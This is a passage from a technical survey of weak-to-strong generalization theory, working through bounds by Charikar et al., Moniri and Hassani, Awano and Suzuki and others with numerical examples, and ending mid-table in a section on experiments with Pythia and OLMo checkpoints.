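A student with enough overlap can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, which a student with an ordinary penalty cannot do. Moniri and Hassani simulated this with 500 inputs and overlaps of 0, 0.68, 0.89 and 0.98. The student never beat its supervisor when there was little overlap, but with more overlap it did for some penalties.

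Moniri and Hassani say that a student could get such a preference from an architecture that suits the task or from pretraining on related tasks. The formula is the same in both cases because it depends only on the overlap. But a useful preference is unlikely to arise by chance. With 500 inputs, a randomly chosen direction typically has an overlap of about 0.045 with the target, and squaring this leaves 0.2% of the possible benefit. Architectures have broad preferences, such as one for low-degree patterns, which help on any task with a suitably simple answer. A preference for one specific direction among hundreds almost has to come from data or from a designer who already knows something about the task.

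## What prior knowledge do the guarantees assume?

Most theorems that guarantee a gain for a pretrained student assume that pretraining has already supplied whatever the supervisor cannot teach. Depending on the theorem, this may be a complete set of features for the task, a single direction, a small subspace that contains the right direction, or a concept the student can already apply, and the simplest guarantee assumes the most prior knowledge.

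### Disagreement as a measure of gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that keeps its pretrained features frozen and learns only how to combine them. The task is to predict a number, with squared error. They prove that

student error ≤ supervisor error − disagreement

The inequality of Xu and colleagues contains these same terms and a remainder. Measuring the disagreement, which Charikar and colleagues call misfit, doesn't require correct labels. So where the inequality holds, it gives a minimum for the student's gain even on a task that nobody can grade.

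The proof requires two conditions on the set of functions that the student can reach in training. First, the set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two functions in it. The set of all linear combinations of fixed features is convex. Second, the set must contain the correct answer function, which is the realizability assumption. For a student with frozen features, this means that some weighting of those features gives the correct answer on every input, so the strong ceiling has no error.

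The argument starts by splitting the gap between the truth and the supervisor at the student's position:

supervisor error = student error + disagreement + 2 × average of (truth − student) × (student − supervisor)

The inequality follows if the last average is not negative. To see why it can't be, suppose the student moves its predictions a small fraction *t* of the way towards the truth. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the student could have reached this new function too. The move changes the disagreement by

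*t*² × student error + 2*t* × average of (truth − student) × (student − supervisor)

Training minimizes the disagreement over the set, so this change cannot be negative. Dividing the change by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero removes the first term and leaves the average, so the average cannot be negative either.

Geometrically, the student is the projection of the supervisor onto the reachable set, meaning the point in the set closest to the supervisor. The inequality is a version of Pythagoras's theorem for projections.

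### An example in the plane

Suppose a task has only two inputs. A function is then a point in the plane whose coordinates are its predictions on the two inputs, and the error is the sum of the two squared differences. Suppose also that the student's features force it to predict 0 on the second input, so it can represent only functions on the horizontal axis.

If the truth is (1, 0) and the supervisor predicts (0.8, 0.6), the supervisor's error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The student learns (0.8, 0), the point on the axis closest to the supervisor's prediction. Its error is 0.2² = 0.04, and its disagreement with the supervisor is 0.6² = 0.36. The supervisor's error minus the disagreement is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, which matches the student's error, so the inequality holds with equality.

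The student corrected the mistake on the second input because it couldn't reproduce it, but it fully copied the mistake on the first input because it could predict 0.8. A student that could represent every point in the plane would have learned (0.8, 0.6) and gained nothing. The features must therefore be able to represent the truth but unable to represent at least some of the supervisor's mistakes. A large untrained network may satisfy realizability because it can fit almost any function, but if it trains until it matches the weak labels everywhere, the disagreement is zero and so is the guaranteed gain.

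If the truth is instead (0.6, 0.8), which is off the axis, the supervisor's error falls to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The student still learns (0.8, 0), so its error is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, more than eight times the supervisor's. The inequality would require an error of at most 0.08 − 0.36 = −0.28, which is impossible.

In both cases the student saw the same labels, learned the same function and disagreed with its supervisor by 0.36. In one case the disagreement measures how much the student gained, and in the other it comes from a correct part of the answer that the student cannot represent. The two cases cannot be distinguished by measuring disagreement without an independent reason to believe that the student's features suit the task.

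### When the truth is out of reach

Charikar and colleagues also give a bound that does not require realizability. Write *ε* for the error of the strong ceiling, the best function in the student's set. With unlimited weak labels, the proof gives

student error ≤ supervisor error − disagreement + 2*ε* + 2√(*ε* × supervisor error) + 2√(*ε* × *a*)

where *a* is the average squared difference between the student and the ceiling. If *ε* is zero, the extra terms vanish and the original inequality returns. If they add up to at least as much as the disagreement, the bound is no lower than the supervisor's own error and does not guarantee any gain.

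The table applies the bound to the example, with the supervisor fixed at (0.8, 0.6) and the student at (0.8, 0).

| Truth | Ceiling error (*ε*) | Supervisor error | Student error | Bound on student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 1.77 |

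The guarantee tolerates a small gap in the student's features but weakens quickly as the gap grows. The extra terms in the bound grow with the square root of the ceiling error *ε*, so even a small error has a large effect. A ceiling error of 0.04 almost cancels the guarantee, although the student still performs much better than its supervisor.

A limited number of weak labels weakens the guarantee further. The published version of the bound includes terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making these terms ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

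Charikar and colleagues used molecular property prediction to test how well disagreement predicts the gain on real data. The student was a BERT network (an older type of language model) pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs, and the supervisors were much smaller networks pretrained for two. The gain followed the disagreement fairly closely across supervisors, but the exact inequality did not hold. On ESOL, one of the three datasets, the supervisor's error minus the disagreement was −0.89 for one supervisor, while the student's error was 1.39. On Lipop, another dataset, the figures for the best student were 0.90 and 1.07.

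Supervisor error minus disagreement was still useful for ranking students. The student with the lowest value was the most accurate on ESOL and Lipop, but not on the third dataset, FreeSolv.

### Reversing the roles

Another of their experiments shows how much this account depends on pretraining. The researchers pretrained a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student on ten synthetic tasks that shared the same hidden features, with 2,000 examples of each task. The supervisor then labelled new tasks built on those features for the student, and the student's gain over the supervisor almost equalled the disagreement between them.

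Charikar and colleagues repeated the experiment with five pretraining tasks and 250 examples of each. The larger network now had too little data to learn good features, and the smaller one learned better ones. Disagreement between the eight-layer student and its supervisor still matched the change in error, but error now rose with disagreement instead of falling. They conclude that the quality of a model's features, rather than size alone, should decide which model counts as strong.

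They offer language learning as an analogy. Someone who speaks Spanish and French already has much of the knowledge that Italian requires and can combine it, while someone who speaks only English has less to combine. A teacher with poor Italian might be enough for the first learner. If pretraining has given a large model no comparable knowledge for a task, the theorem does not imply that the model will do better than its supervisor.

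### Extensions to other kinds of task

The original theorem covers only numerical predictions with squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* proves a similar inequality for classification, which is what most weak-to-strong experiments test. It measures disagreement with the KL divergence, whose value depends on which of the two sets of predicted probabilities comes first. The guarantee requires training with the student's probabilities first, the reverse of the standard loss. Ordinary classifiers with one trained layer do not form a convex set, so the paper uses weighted averages of many such classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks as their number grows. The result still assumes realizability.

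The inequality of Xu and colleagues doesn't assume realizability or convexity, but its remainder can cancel the gain. In the plane example with the truth at (0.6, 0.8) and a single fixed supervisor, the remainder is 0.96, so the student's error is 0.08 − 0.36 + 0.96 = 0.68. Dropping these assumptions makes the inequality hold in more cases but doesn't make a gain more likely, and calculating the remainder in this example requires knowing the truth.

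Disagreement also limits the gain from above. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for classification that

supervisor error − student error ≤ *C* × √disagreement

where *C* is a constant and the KL divergence measures both error and disagreement. The result needs no realizability. It also allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount. A student must therefore disagree with its supervisor in order to improve on it, while ordinary training on weak labels works to remove the disagreement. Whether disagreement helps depends on what the student's features can express, about which this bound assumes nothing.

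### A direction the weak labels do not contain

A student with frozen features can only reweight them. Moniri and Hassani also analyse students whose features change during training, using the model with one easy and one hard component. They illustrate the two components with a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly easy to learn but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so a model may already have learned it elsewhere.

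The correct answer is a sum of two parts:

answer = easy function of (input along direction *E*) + hard function of (input along direction *H*)

The directions *E* and *H* are perpendicular, and each input is a vector of independent Gaussian variables. Both networks have two layers, and the theorems cover a single training step on the first layer.

What makes a component easy or hard is whether this step can detect it. The step moves the weights mainly along the average of label × input. Suppose the easy function is *z* and the hard one is *z*² − 1, where *z* is the input along the relevant direction. The averages are

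easy: average of *z* × *z* = 1

hard: average of (*z*² − 1) × *z* = 0

The hard average is zero because positive and negative values of *z* cancel. Even with correct labels, a supervisor that starts from random weights learns *E* but, in the limit of very many inputs and examples, has no alignment with *H*.

The weak model's predictions therefore carry no usable information about *H*, so the student cannot learn that direction from them. The overlap mechanism doesn't help either, because the two components vary independently and the labels agree with the hard one no more often than chance. The theorem assumes that the student starts with some alignment with *H* from pretraining on other tasks. After one step on the weak labels, the student is aligned with both directions.

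The student does not need to be larger than its supervisor. In both networks, the number of units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the student's advantage comes entirely from its head start on *H*. A student of any size starting from random weights would, like its supervisor, end up with only the easy component.

The guarantee also covers only the alignment of the weights, and only for one step. It does not show that the student's predictions are more accurate. Moniri and Hassani warn that training too long on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget *H*, since fitting those labels does not require that direction.

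### A subspace instead of a direction

Awano and Suzuki assume less: their student knows only the *s*-dimensional subspace that contains its target direction, and it trains for many steps.

The task is reward modeling. A list of *d* numbers represents a prompt and a reply, and the correct score is a sum of contributions from several skills, each with its own direction. The supervisor has learned one of these skills, the target. The student has a separate group of units for each skill and has already learned the other skills.

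Pretraining gives the student a better starting point and lets it generate its own training inputs, almost all of which lie in the target subspace. The share outside must shrink faster than 1/√*s*, which is 10% for *s* = 100. The supervisor scores these inputs, and the training method clips the scores and applies a nonlinear function that makes the target direction easier to detect.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs about *s*^(3/2) steps, which is 1,000 when *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100. Any method that draws its inputs from all 10,000 dimensions needs on the order of 10,000 examples to find the direction. The student's advantage disappears once *s* exceeds *d*^(2/3), about 460 here. If pretraining had narrowed the search to 1,000 dimensions instead of 100, the estimate would be more than 30,000 steps.

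### The error floor

The theorem does not promise perfect alignment. The student's alignment error, which is 1 minus its overlap with the target, has a floor equal to the largest of three quantities:

- the supervisor's prediction error on the target skill
- the supervisor's own alignment error
- the share of training inputs outside the target subspace

The floor must be at most about 1/√*s*. For *s* = 100, the supervisor's overlap with the target must already be around 0.9 or higher, so the supervisor is weak only in that it has a single skill.

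The theorem therefore does not show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task. It could hold even if the student's PGR on that task were 0. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the supervisor because it gains the target skill and keeps its other skills, which the supervisor never had. That is a real benefit, but Burns and colleagues measured a different effect.

Most of the work of learning the target skill also happens while training the supervisor, before the weak labels exist, so the student can then learn quickly. Awano and Suzuki describe how to train a suitable supervisor on correct labels, given knowledge of the same subspace. For a target as hard to detect as the one in their simulation, this takes on the order of *d*² × *s* examples, or ten billion with *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100. Without the subspace, it would take on the order of *d*³, or a trillion.

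### Protecting the student's other skills

A student that learns one skill from weak labels can lose others, particularly if the skills' directions are similar. Awano and Suzuki prove that each other skill has lost little of its alignment when their training procedure stops. The possible loss depends on how far the units for that skill extend into the target subspace, on the alignment error allowed for the target, and on noise from training. The result also requires the skill to have many more units than the target, a smaller weight in the total score, or both.

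They present this as a justification for early stopping. In the random feature networks, stopping early kept the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Here it protects what the student already knew. The theorem does not cover a student that keeps training after it has learned the target.

For comparison, they analyse ordinary finetuning on correct labels, with inputs drawn from all *d* dimensions. Units for a skill similar to the target turn towards the target before the target's own units have learned it, and the original skill is lost. A simulation with 1,024 dimensions, a 128-dimensional subspace and two skills with an overlap of 0.3 showed both outcomes. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the target units that started with enough overlap reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target, and the other skill's units kept an alignment close to 1.0 with their own skill.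 After 20 million steps of ordinary finetuning, the other skill's units had an alignment of about 0.8 with the target, and the target's own units were still learning.

This does not mean that weak labels are safer than correct ones, because the two procedures also differ in where the inputs come from and how they transform the labels. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that a finetuning method that penalised large changes could probably avoid the forgetting. Their theorem also leaves the output layer untrained. If that layer were trained on the supervisor's scores, training would not reward using the other skills, and their output weights would shrink towards zero.

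### A mixture of known concepts

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo et al., 2025) describes prior knowledge as a collection of concepts. Before finetuning, the strong model's answers are a weighted mixture of what several concepts would produce. The target is one of these concepts, and the supervisor demonstrates it imperfectly. In the paper's main example, the target is to talk like a pirate. The supervisor, Falcon-7B, talks like a pirate but gets facts wrong, while the strong model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gets them right but doesn't talk like a pirate unless prompted.

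They prove that naive finetuning has a lower limit on its error that more data cannot remove. Regularization keeps the finetuned model somewhere between the weak labels and the original model. If *q* is the weight on the weak labels, then

student error ≥ *q*² × supervisor error + (1 − *q*)² × original model's error + *q*(1 − *q*) × (1 − *α*)(1 − *c*)

where *α* is the original weight of the target concept and *c* measures how closely the supervisor matches it. The limit applies to systematic errors, since a student trained without regularization can average away random noise.

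Suppose the model has five equally weighted concepts, so *α* is 0.2. With *c* = 0.8 and all concepts on the same scale, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the original model's is 0.80. If the student fits the weak labels fully, it copies the supervisor's systematic error and stays at 0.40. With *q* = 2/3, the limit is about 0.30, and no other choice of *q* lowers it noticeably. Naive finetuning may thus beat the supervisor slightly, but it cannot bring the error close to zero.

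If the student instead considers only mixtures of the concepts it already has, it is again projecting onto a convex set that contains the truth. In the example, the mixture closest to the supervisor gives the target concept a weight of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04, and its error is 0.032. The mixture disagrees with the supervisor by 0.368, so its error is again the supervisor's error of 0.40 minus the disagreement.

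A real language model has no list of concepts to search. Somerstep and colleagues instead place some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, let it infer the intended concept and have it answer the other training questions again. They then finetune the model on these refined answers. Their error bound for this method contains the term

(total weight of the other concepts / weight of the target concept) × e^(−*r* × number of examples in the prompt)

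where *r* is larger for a better supervisor. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the noise in the answers has a variance of 1. Getting this term below 0.01 takes about 340 examples if the target concept has a weight of 0.2, and about 650 if its weight is 0.001. A concept 200 times rarer therefore needs only about twice as many examples. If the weight is zero, the term is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for any number of examples. In this model, a rare skill and an absent one are entirely different cases.

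### Tests on language models

In the pirate experiments, naive finetuning taught the style but made the answers substantially less accurate than the original model's. Refinement taught most of the style and kept accuracy close to the original. With Llama 2 as the supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as the student, the refined model scored 7.33 out of 10 for content and 7.99 for style on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A chain of training through GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 3.79 for content and 8.42 for style. GPT-4o assigned the scores.

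On mathematics, naive finetuning on weak labels often made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate, while refinement raised its accuracy above the original level. GPT-4o-mini gained little from refinement. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student performs better than it did before finetuning, which is a stricter test than PGR.

The students were capable of all these tasks from the start. GPT-3.5-Turbo could produce correct pirate-style answers from a few examples in its prompt alone. The experiments support refinement as a method of elicitation, but they do not test concepts missing from the student's mixture, and the theory offers no method for such concepts.

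### What each guarantee requires

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* accepts that strong regularization or a suitable architecture can replace pretraining under specific assumptions, and it claims a central role for pretraining only in large language models. The guarantees below all require the student to have certain properties before it sees a weak label.

| Result | What the student must already have | What follows if it does not |
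|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, disagreement inequality | Features that can express the correct answer, exactly or very nearly | The student can be worse than its supervisor, and disagreement no longer measures a gain |
| Moniri and Hassani, easy and hard directions | Some alignment with the hard direction | The student learns only the easy component, as its supervisor did |
| Awano and Suzuki, subspace model | A small subspace that contains the target direction, and the ability to generate inputs from it | The search loses its speed advantage, and the theorem no longer applies if too many inputs fall outside the subspace |
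| Somerstep and colleagues, mixture of concepts | The target concept, with a weight above zero | Refinement has no guarantee of finding the concept, and naive finetuning still copies the supervisor's systematic errors |

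## When does learning from weak labels fail without pretraining?

Without pretraining, learning from weak labels fails when the answer depends on a pattern that is barely detectable when training starts from random weights, and the student has too few examples to search for it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a result of this kind for an idealised model. It uses this result and a study of partly trained language models to argue that language models need pretraining to surpass their supervisors. However, the failure in the proof also occurs when the student has correct labels, and more data or a different training method can prevent it.

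### One hidden direction

The paper uses a single-index model, in which the correct answer depends on just one weighted sum of an input's *d* numbers:

answer = *f*(*z*), where *z* = *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*_d*x*_d

The weights *v* form the hidden direction. Every model in the setup is given the function *f* and only has to estimate *v*. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling are therefore the same kind of model. The "strong" student has no extra units or layers, and its only possible advantage is a better starting point.

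A random guess is a poor start when *d* is large. In *d* dimensions, we can choose *d* perpendicular directions with the target as one of them, and the squares of the guess's overlaps with these directions add up to 1. The guess is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared overlap with the target averages 1/*d*, and the overlap itself is typically about 1/√*d*. With 10,000 dimensions, the overlap is only about 0.01.

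### The information exponent

Whether training can enlarge such a small overlap depends on *f*. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, capture this dependence in a single number, the information exponent. They write the average loss as a function of the overlap *m*. Close to *m* = 0, the loss falls in proportion to *m*ᵏ for some whole number *k*, which is the information exponent. The push that training gives the overlap is the slope of this curve, so it is proportional to *m*^(*k* − 1). At an overlap of 0.01, the push is of order

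- 1 if *k* = 1
- 0.01 if *k* = 2
- 0.0001 if *k* = 3

Many common functions have an exponent of 1, including *z*, ReLU and the sigmoid. The functions *z*² and |*z*| have an exponent of 2 because they take the same value at *z* and −*z* and so have no overall upward or downward trend.

A small change to a function can raise its exponent. The function *z*³ has an exponent of 1 because it tends to rise with *z*. If *z* follows a standard bell curve, the averages of *z* × *z*³ and *z* × 3*z* are both 3. Subtracting 3*z* therefore removes the trend, and *z*³ − 3*z* has an exponent of 3.

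### The failure lemma

The negative result in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* covers functions with an exponent of 3 or more. The paper adapts it from a theorem in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025). A model starts in a random direction and trains on a fixed multiple of *d* examples, such as 10*d* or 100*d*, using each one once. As *d* grows, the change in the model's distance from the target shrinks to zero, so the model stays nearly perpendicular to the target, at a distance of about √2.

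The lemma applies to the strong ceiling, so the strong ceiling scores worse than the supervisor, whose overlap is assumed to be fixed. The paper concludes that a student without enough pretraining cannot surpass its supervisor in this setting.

The failure described by the lemma is not specific to weak supervision, since correct labels do not help either. The lemma also does not explain how the supervisor got its overlap. A supervisor that started at random and trained on the same amount of data would have failed in the same way, so the actual supervisor must have had some pretraining, more data or a better training method. The student could have used any of these too.

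### How much data removes the obstacle

The failure lemma holds when the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*. Ben Arous and colleagues work out how many examples training from a random start needs. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent | Examples needed | With *d* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* | 10,000 |
| 2 | *d* log *d* | 92,000 |
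| 3 | *d*² | 100 million |
| 4 | *d*³ | 1 trillion |

The model's overlap with the target approaches 1 with enough examples and stays close to zero with too few. For exponents of 3 and above, the proof that training fails with too few examples assumes fairly small training steps. If the steps can be larger, the proof rules out success only below about *d*^1.5 examples for an exponent of 3, or one million in the table's example.

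The *d*² arises because the initial push is weak and individual examples are noisy. With an exponent of 3, each training step adds roughly (step size / *d*) × *m*² to the overlap *m*. At a step size of 1, increasing the overlap from 0.01 to a sizeable value takes about a million steps. But each example also shifts the overlap slightly at random, and over a million steps these shifts add up to about 0.1, far more than the initial 0.01. Keeping the random shifts small enough requires steps about 100 times smaller, and so about 100 times as many.

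Almost all the data goes into this search. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that once the overlap is sizeable, the rest of the learning takes only on the order of *d* examples, whatever the exponent. They simulated *z*³ − 3*z* in 3,000 dimensions with 30,000 examples per dimension, or 90 million in total. Models that started at random used nearly all of these examples to move their overlap away from zero. Models that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly in runs with 500 examples per dimension.

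In this model, pretraining helps by shortening the search. *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* proves that it can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor that grows as a power of *d*. But Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) show in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* that too much pretraining can slow down later LoRA finetuning on single-index tasks. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights.

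### Changing the training method

The search can also become much shorter without pretraining. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) describes several methods that lower the exponent by transforming the labels before training. For *z*³ − 3*z*, squaring the labels lowers the exponent to 2, because the squared labels tend to be larger when *z* is far from zero in either direction. With 10,000 dimensions, this reduces the number of examples needed from about 100 million to about 92,000.

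The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any such transformation can reach. Awano and Suzuki, who use such a transformation in their procedure, note that for polynomials it is 2 if the function is the same for *z* and −*z* and 1 otherwise, so it is 1 for *z*³ − 3*z*. Even without a separate transformation, the learning rate can affect which exponent governs ordinary training, according to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025).

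These remedies would let an untrained ceiling learn the task, but would not help an untrained student surpass its supervisor. The weak labels depend on the supervisor's direction instead of the true one. If the inputs have no structure that hints at the target, the labels provide no information about it beyond the supervisor's direction. A student that completes its search will then find that direction and match its supervisor, for a PGR of about 0, unless it has another source of information about the target.

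### What a warm start provides

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the second source is the inputs, which vary more along one direction, called the spike, than along any other. Pretraining finds this direction by applying principal component analysis to unlabelled examples. The student starts from the result and uses the weak labels to decide which of its two opposite orientations is correct. If the spike has a large overlap with the target, the student starts close to the target.

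The positive theorem covers a region around the target in which every direction has an overlap of at least *τ* with it. Within this region, training on weak labels pulls the student towards the target, apart from a bias that comes from the supervisor's mistakes. The paper proves that, on average and up to a term that vanishes as *d* grows,

squared distance from target ≤ *r* × (2 − 2*τ*) + (1 − *r*) × floor

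The quantity 2 − 2*τ* is the squared distance at the edge of the region. The weight *r* is 1 at the start and falls during training, so the bound moves from the starting error towards the floor:

floor = 7*δG*/*μ* + 2*φ*²/*μ*²

Here *δ* is the step size, *G* the amount of noise in the training steps, *μ* a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the target, and *φ* a limit on the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but the second remains no matter how long the student trains, unless the supervisor improves.

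The theorem requires four conditions:

- The spike must be strong enough to detect in the unlabelled examples.
- The spike's overlap with the target must exceed *τ* by a margin that allows for errors in estimating the spike.
- The supervisor's bias *φ* must be at most *μ* × √((1 − *τ*)/2).
- The step size must be small enough for the student to stay in the region.

Suppose *τ* is 0.7 and there are ten unlabelled examples per dimension. The inputs have a variance of 1 in most directions, and the spike must add more than 0.54. If the spike adds 1, its overlap with the target must be at least 0.77.

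A narrower region makes every condition stricter. As *τ* approaches 1, the spike must almost coincide with the target, and the allowed bias and step size shrink to zero. In the paper's interpretation, a narrow region represents a difficult task, which would mean difficult tasks need both better pretraining and better weak labels.

### Does the theorem guarantee a gain?

The student starts inside the region, and the theorem shows that further training will not push it out. If the supervisor lies outside the region, the student is already closer to the target after pretraining, once the weak labels have determined its orientation. The bound therefore does not show that weak labels help the student overtake its supervisor.

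If the supervisor lies inside the region, the bound cannot certify any gain. A student that matched its supervisor exactly would fit every weak label, so training would give it no push. At that point, the bias must be large enough to cancel the pull towards the target, which requires

*φ* ≥ *μ* × supervisor's distance from the target

The second part of the floor, 2*φ*²/*μ*², is then at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. The starting term is also at least that squared distance, because the supervisor is inside the region. The bound therefore never falls below the supervisor's error.

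The paper's simulations are more informative. They use 200 dimensions and a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5, or a distance of 1 from the target. After 30 training steps, students surpassed the supervisor only if the spike was well enough aligned with the target, and the paper gives an overlap of about 0.6 as sufficient. But a student that starts with an overlap of 0.6 is at a distance of 0.89, so it is ahead of the supervisor before any training. In longer runs of 2,000 steps, a student that started with an overlap of 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 finished ahead of it, but they had also started ahead.

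A test of different learning rates gives better evidence of a gain. A student that started at 0.4, behind its supervisor, ended up closer to the target than the supervisor was when the learning rate was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At rates above about 0.01, all students ended up roughly perpendicular to the target, however well they had started.

Simple geometry suggests how the student at 0.4 could overtake a supervisor at 0.5. If their errors are unrelated, the direction halfway between them has an overlap with the target of

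(0.4 + 0.5) / √(2 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.9 / 1.55 ≈ 0.58

Training moves the student from its starting point towards its supervisor, so it may pass close to this better direction. If training continues, the student reaches the supervisor and its overlap falls back to 0.5. The actual training path may differ, but in the longer simulations error also improved at first and then slowly returned to the supervisor's level. For a student that starts with an overlap of 0.1, the best direction between the two has an overlap of only 0.51, barely above the supervisor's 0.5.

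The student averages two imperfect sources, the supervisor and pretraining, much as the chess models averaged the moves of many players. Without pretraining, the student starts from random weights, which contribute almost nothing to the average in a high-dimensional space.

### Which functions meet the assumptions

The theorem also requires the first and second derivatives of the function *f* to average zero over the distribution of *z*, which is the formal condition for an exponent of at least 3. The first three derivatives must stay within fixed limits. Most of the functions in the paper's examples and simulations fail at least one of these requirements.

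| Function | First derivative averages zero | Second derivative averages zero | Derivatives bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*³ − 3*z* | Only if *z* has a variance of 1 | Yes | No |
| Softplus and GELU, smooth relatives of ReLU | No | No | Yes |
| Smoothed leaky ReLU with its linear trend removed | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 tanh³(*z*) | No | Yes | Yes |
| tanh(*z*) − *cz*, with a suitable *c* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

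The derivative of Softplus is always positive, so its average cannot be zero. The paper mentions Softplus and GELU mainly as functions with bounded derivatives and acknowledges that their ordinary forms may contain simpler trends. It also grants that *z*³ − 3*z* has unbounded derivatives, but argues that the simulated inputs rarely leave a range where the function behaves well.

Another problem with the simulations using *z*³ − 3*z* is that their task is easier than the one in the proof. The function's first derivative is 3*z*² − 3, which averages zero only if *z* has a variance of 1. In the main simulations, the spike adds 15 to the variance along its own direction. If its overlap with the target is 0.6, the variance of *z* is 1 + 15 × 0.36 = 6.4, and the derivative averages 3 × 6.4 − 3 = 16.2. The function then has an upward trend, which the theorem's hard case excludes.

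Only tanh(*z*) − *cz* meets all the requirements. By the paper's calculation, the guaranteed region for this function extends just 0.6 degrees from the target (an overlap of more than 0.9999), so the theorem applies only if pretraining has already found the target almost exactly.

Such a narrow region also requires a great deal of data. In the paper's calculation for this function, the spike adds only 0.05 to the variance, so the first condition requires more than six million unlabelled examples per dimension, or over 60 billion with 10,000 dimensions. The theorem uses the same number of labelled examples. For an exponent of 3, an untrained model needs only around 100 million correctly labelled examples, so with over 60 billion it could have learned the task without a warm start. A stronger spike would reduce the data requirement but also narrow the guaranteed region.

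The paper describes these regions as worst cases and reports that the useful region in its simulations extends to about 50 degrees. But the simulation behind that figure used 2 tanh³(*z*), which has an exponent of 1 because its derivative is never negative and has a positive average. The useful region may be as broad for harder functions, but neither the theorem nor this simulation shows that it is.

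### Why some untrained students succeed

Several theorems in earlier sections show untrained students surpassing their supervisors. They do not contradict the failure lemma, because they concern different targets, amounts of data or architectures.

Some papers use targets that are easier to find. In the linear regressions of Moniri and Hassani, the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, so training pushes strongly towards the right weights from any starting point. Learning the hard direction in their other model fails in the same way but less severely, because its function, *z*² − 1, has an exponent of 2.

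In random feature networks, the student does not have to search for a direction, but the network may have to be extremely large. Oliveira and Paquette's analysis implies that learning a degree-three target with 10,000 inputs would take more than about a trillion units, and that ReLU units without offsets could not learn *z*³ − 3*z* at any network size. The random feature results agree with the failure lemma on this target.

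The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* does have to find new directions from random weights, and it succeeds because its architecture suits the data. Since the hard signal fills its own patch, ReLU passes the full gradient to any filter with even a slight positive overlap with that signal. The gradient does not shrink with the overlap as it does in the single-index model, where the signal is mixed with variation in every other direction. This student needs a number of weak labels that grows only in proportion to the number of values in a patch, and the failure lemma predicts no progress with that amount of data.

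Ben Arous and colleagues give a single-index example in which a linear function cannot learn its target, *z*² − 1. The average loss is the same for every direction, so training doesn't consistently favor any of them and the model's direction changes at random.

Whether the lemma applies to a language model depends on which of these cases its tasks resemble. The paper suggests that complex reasoning is like a function with a high information exponent, because a model cannot easily learn it from scratch. This is an analogy, since no one has measured the exponent of a skill such as writing code or checking a proof. A skill might also consist of many simpler parts that a network can learn one at a time.

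### Testing partly trained language models

The paper's evidence about real language models comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. The researchers tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both openly released models with about seven billion parameters. For OLMo, they used the first 100 checkpoints and then every fifth one. The supervisors were the one-billion-parameter models from the same families.

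The two tasks were reward modeling for helpfulness and reward modeling for harmlessness. For each, the researchers used 4,000 examples to train models on correct labels, another 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing. Students trained for one pass through the weak labels in batches of 16, or 250 updates. The researchers averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

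Students built on the earliest checkpoints performed poorly and did not surpass their supervisors. Student accuracy improved with more pretraining and eventually levelled off, though it fluctuated between checkpoints. The pattern was similar for both model families and both datasets.

For Pythia, the paper places the failures at roughly the first 15 of 154 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The fifteenth checkpoint is step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through pretraining. Eleven of the 15 come from the first 512 steps, so a plot that spaces checkpoints equally makes the period of failure look much longer than it was. The paper calls the change a phase transition but describes it as progressive improvement.

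The researchers also compared student accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints with the accuracy of a linear probe, trained on correct labels using features from the model's last layer, and with the model's evaluation loss, a standard measure of pretraining progress. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit to each measurement accounts for.

| Model and dataset | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
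|---|---|---|
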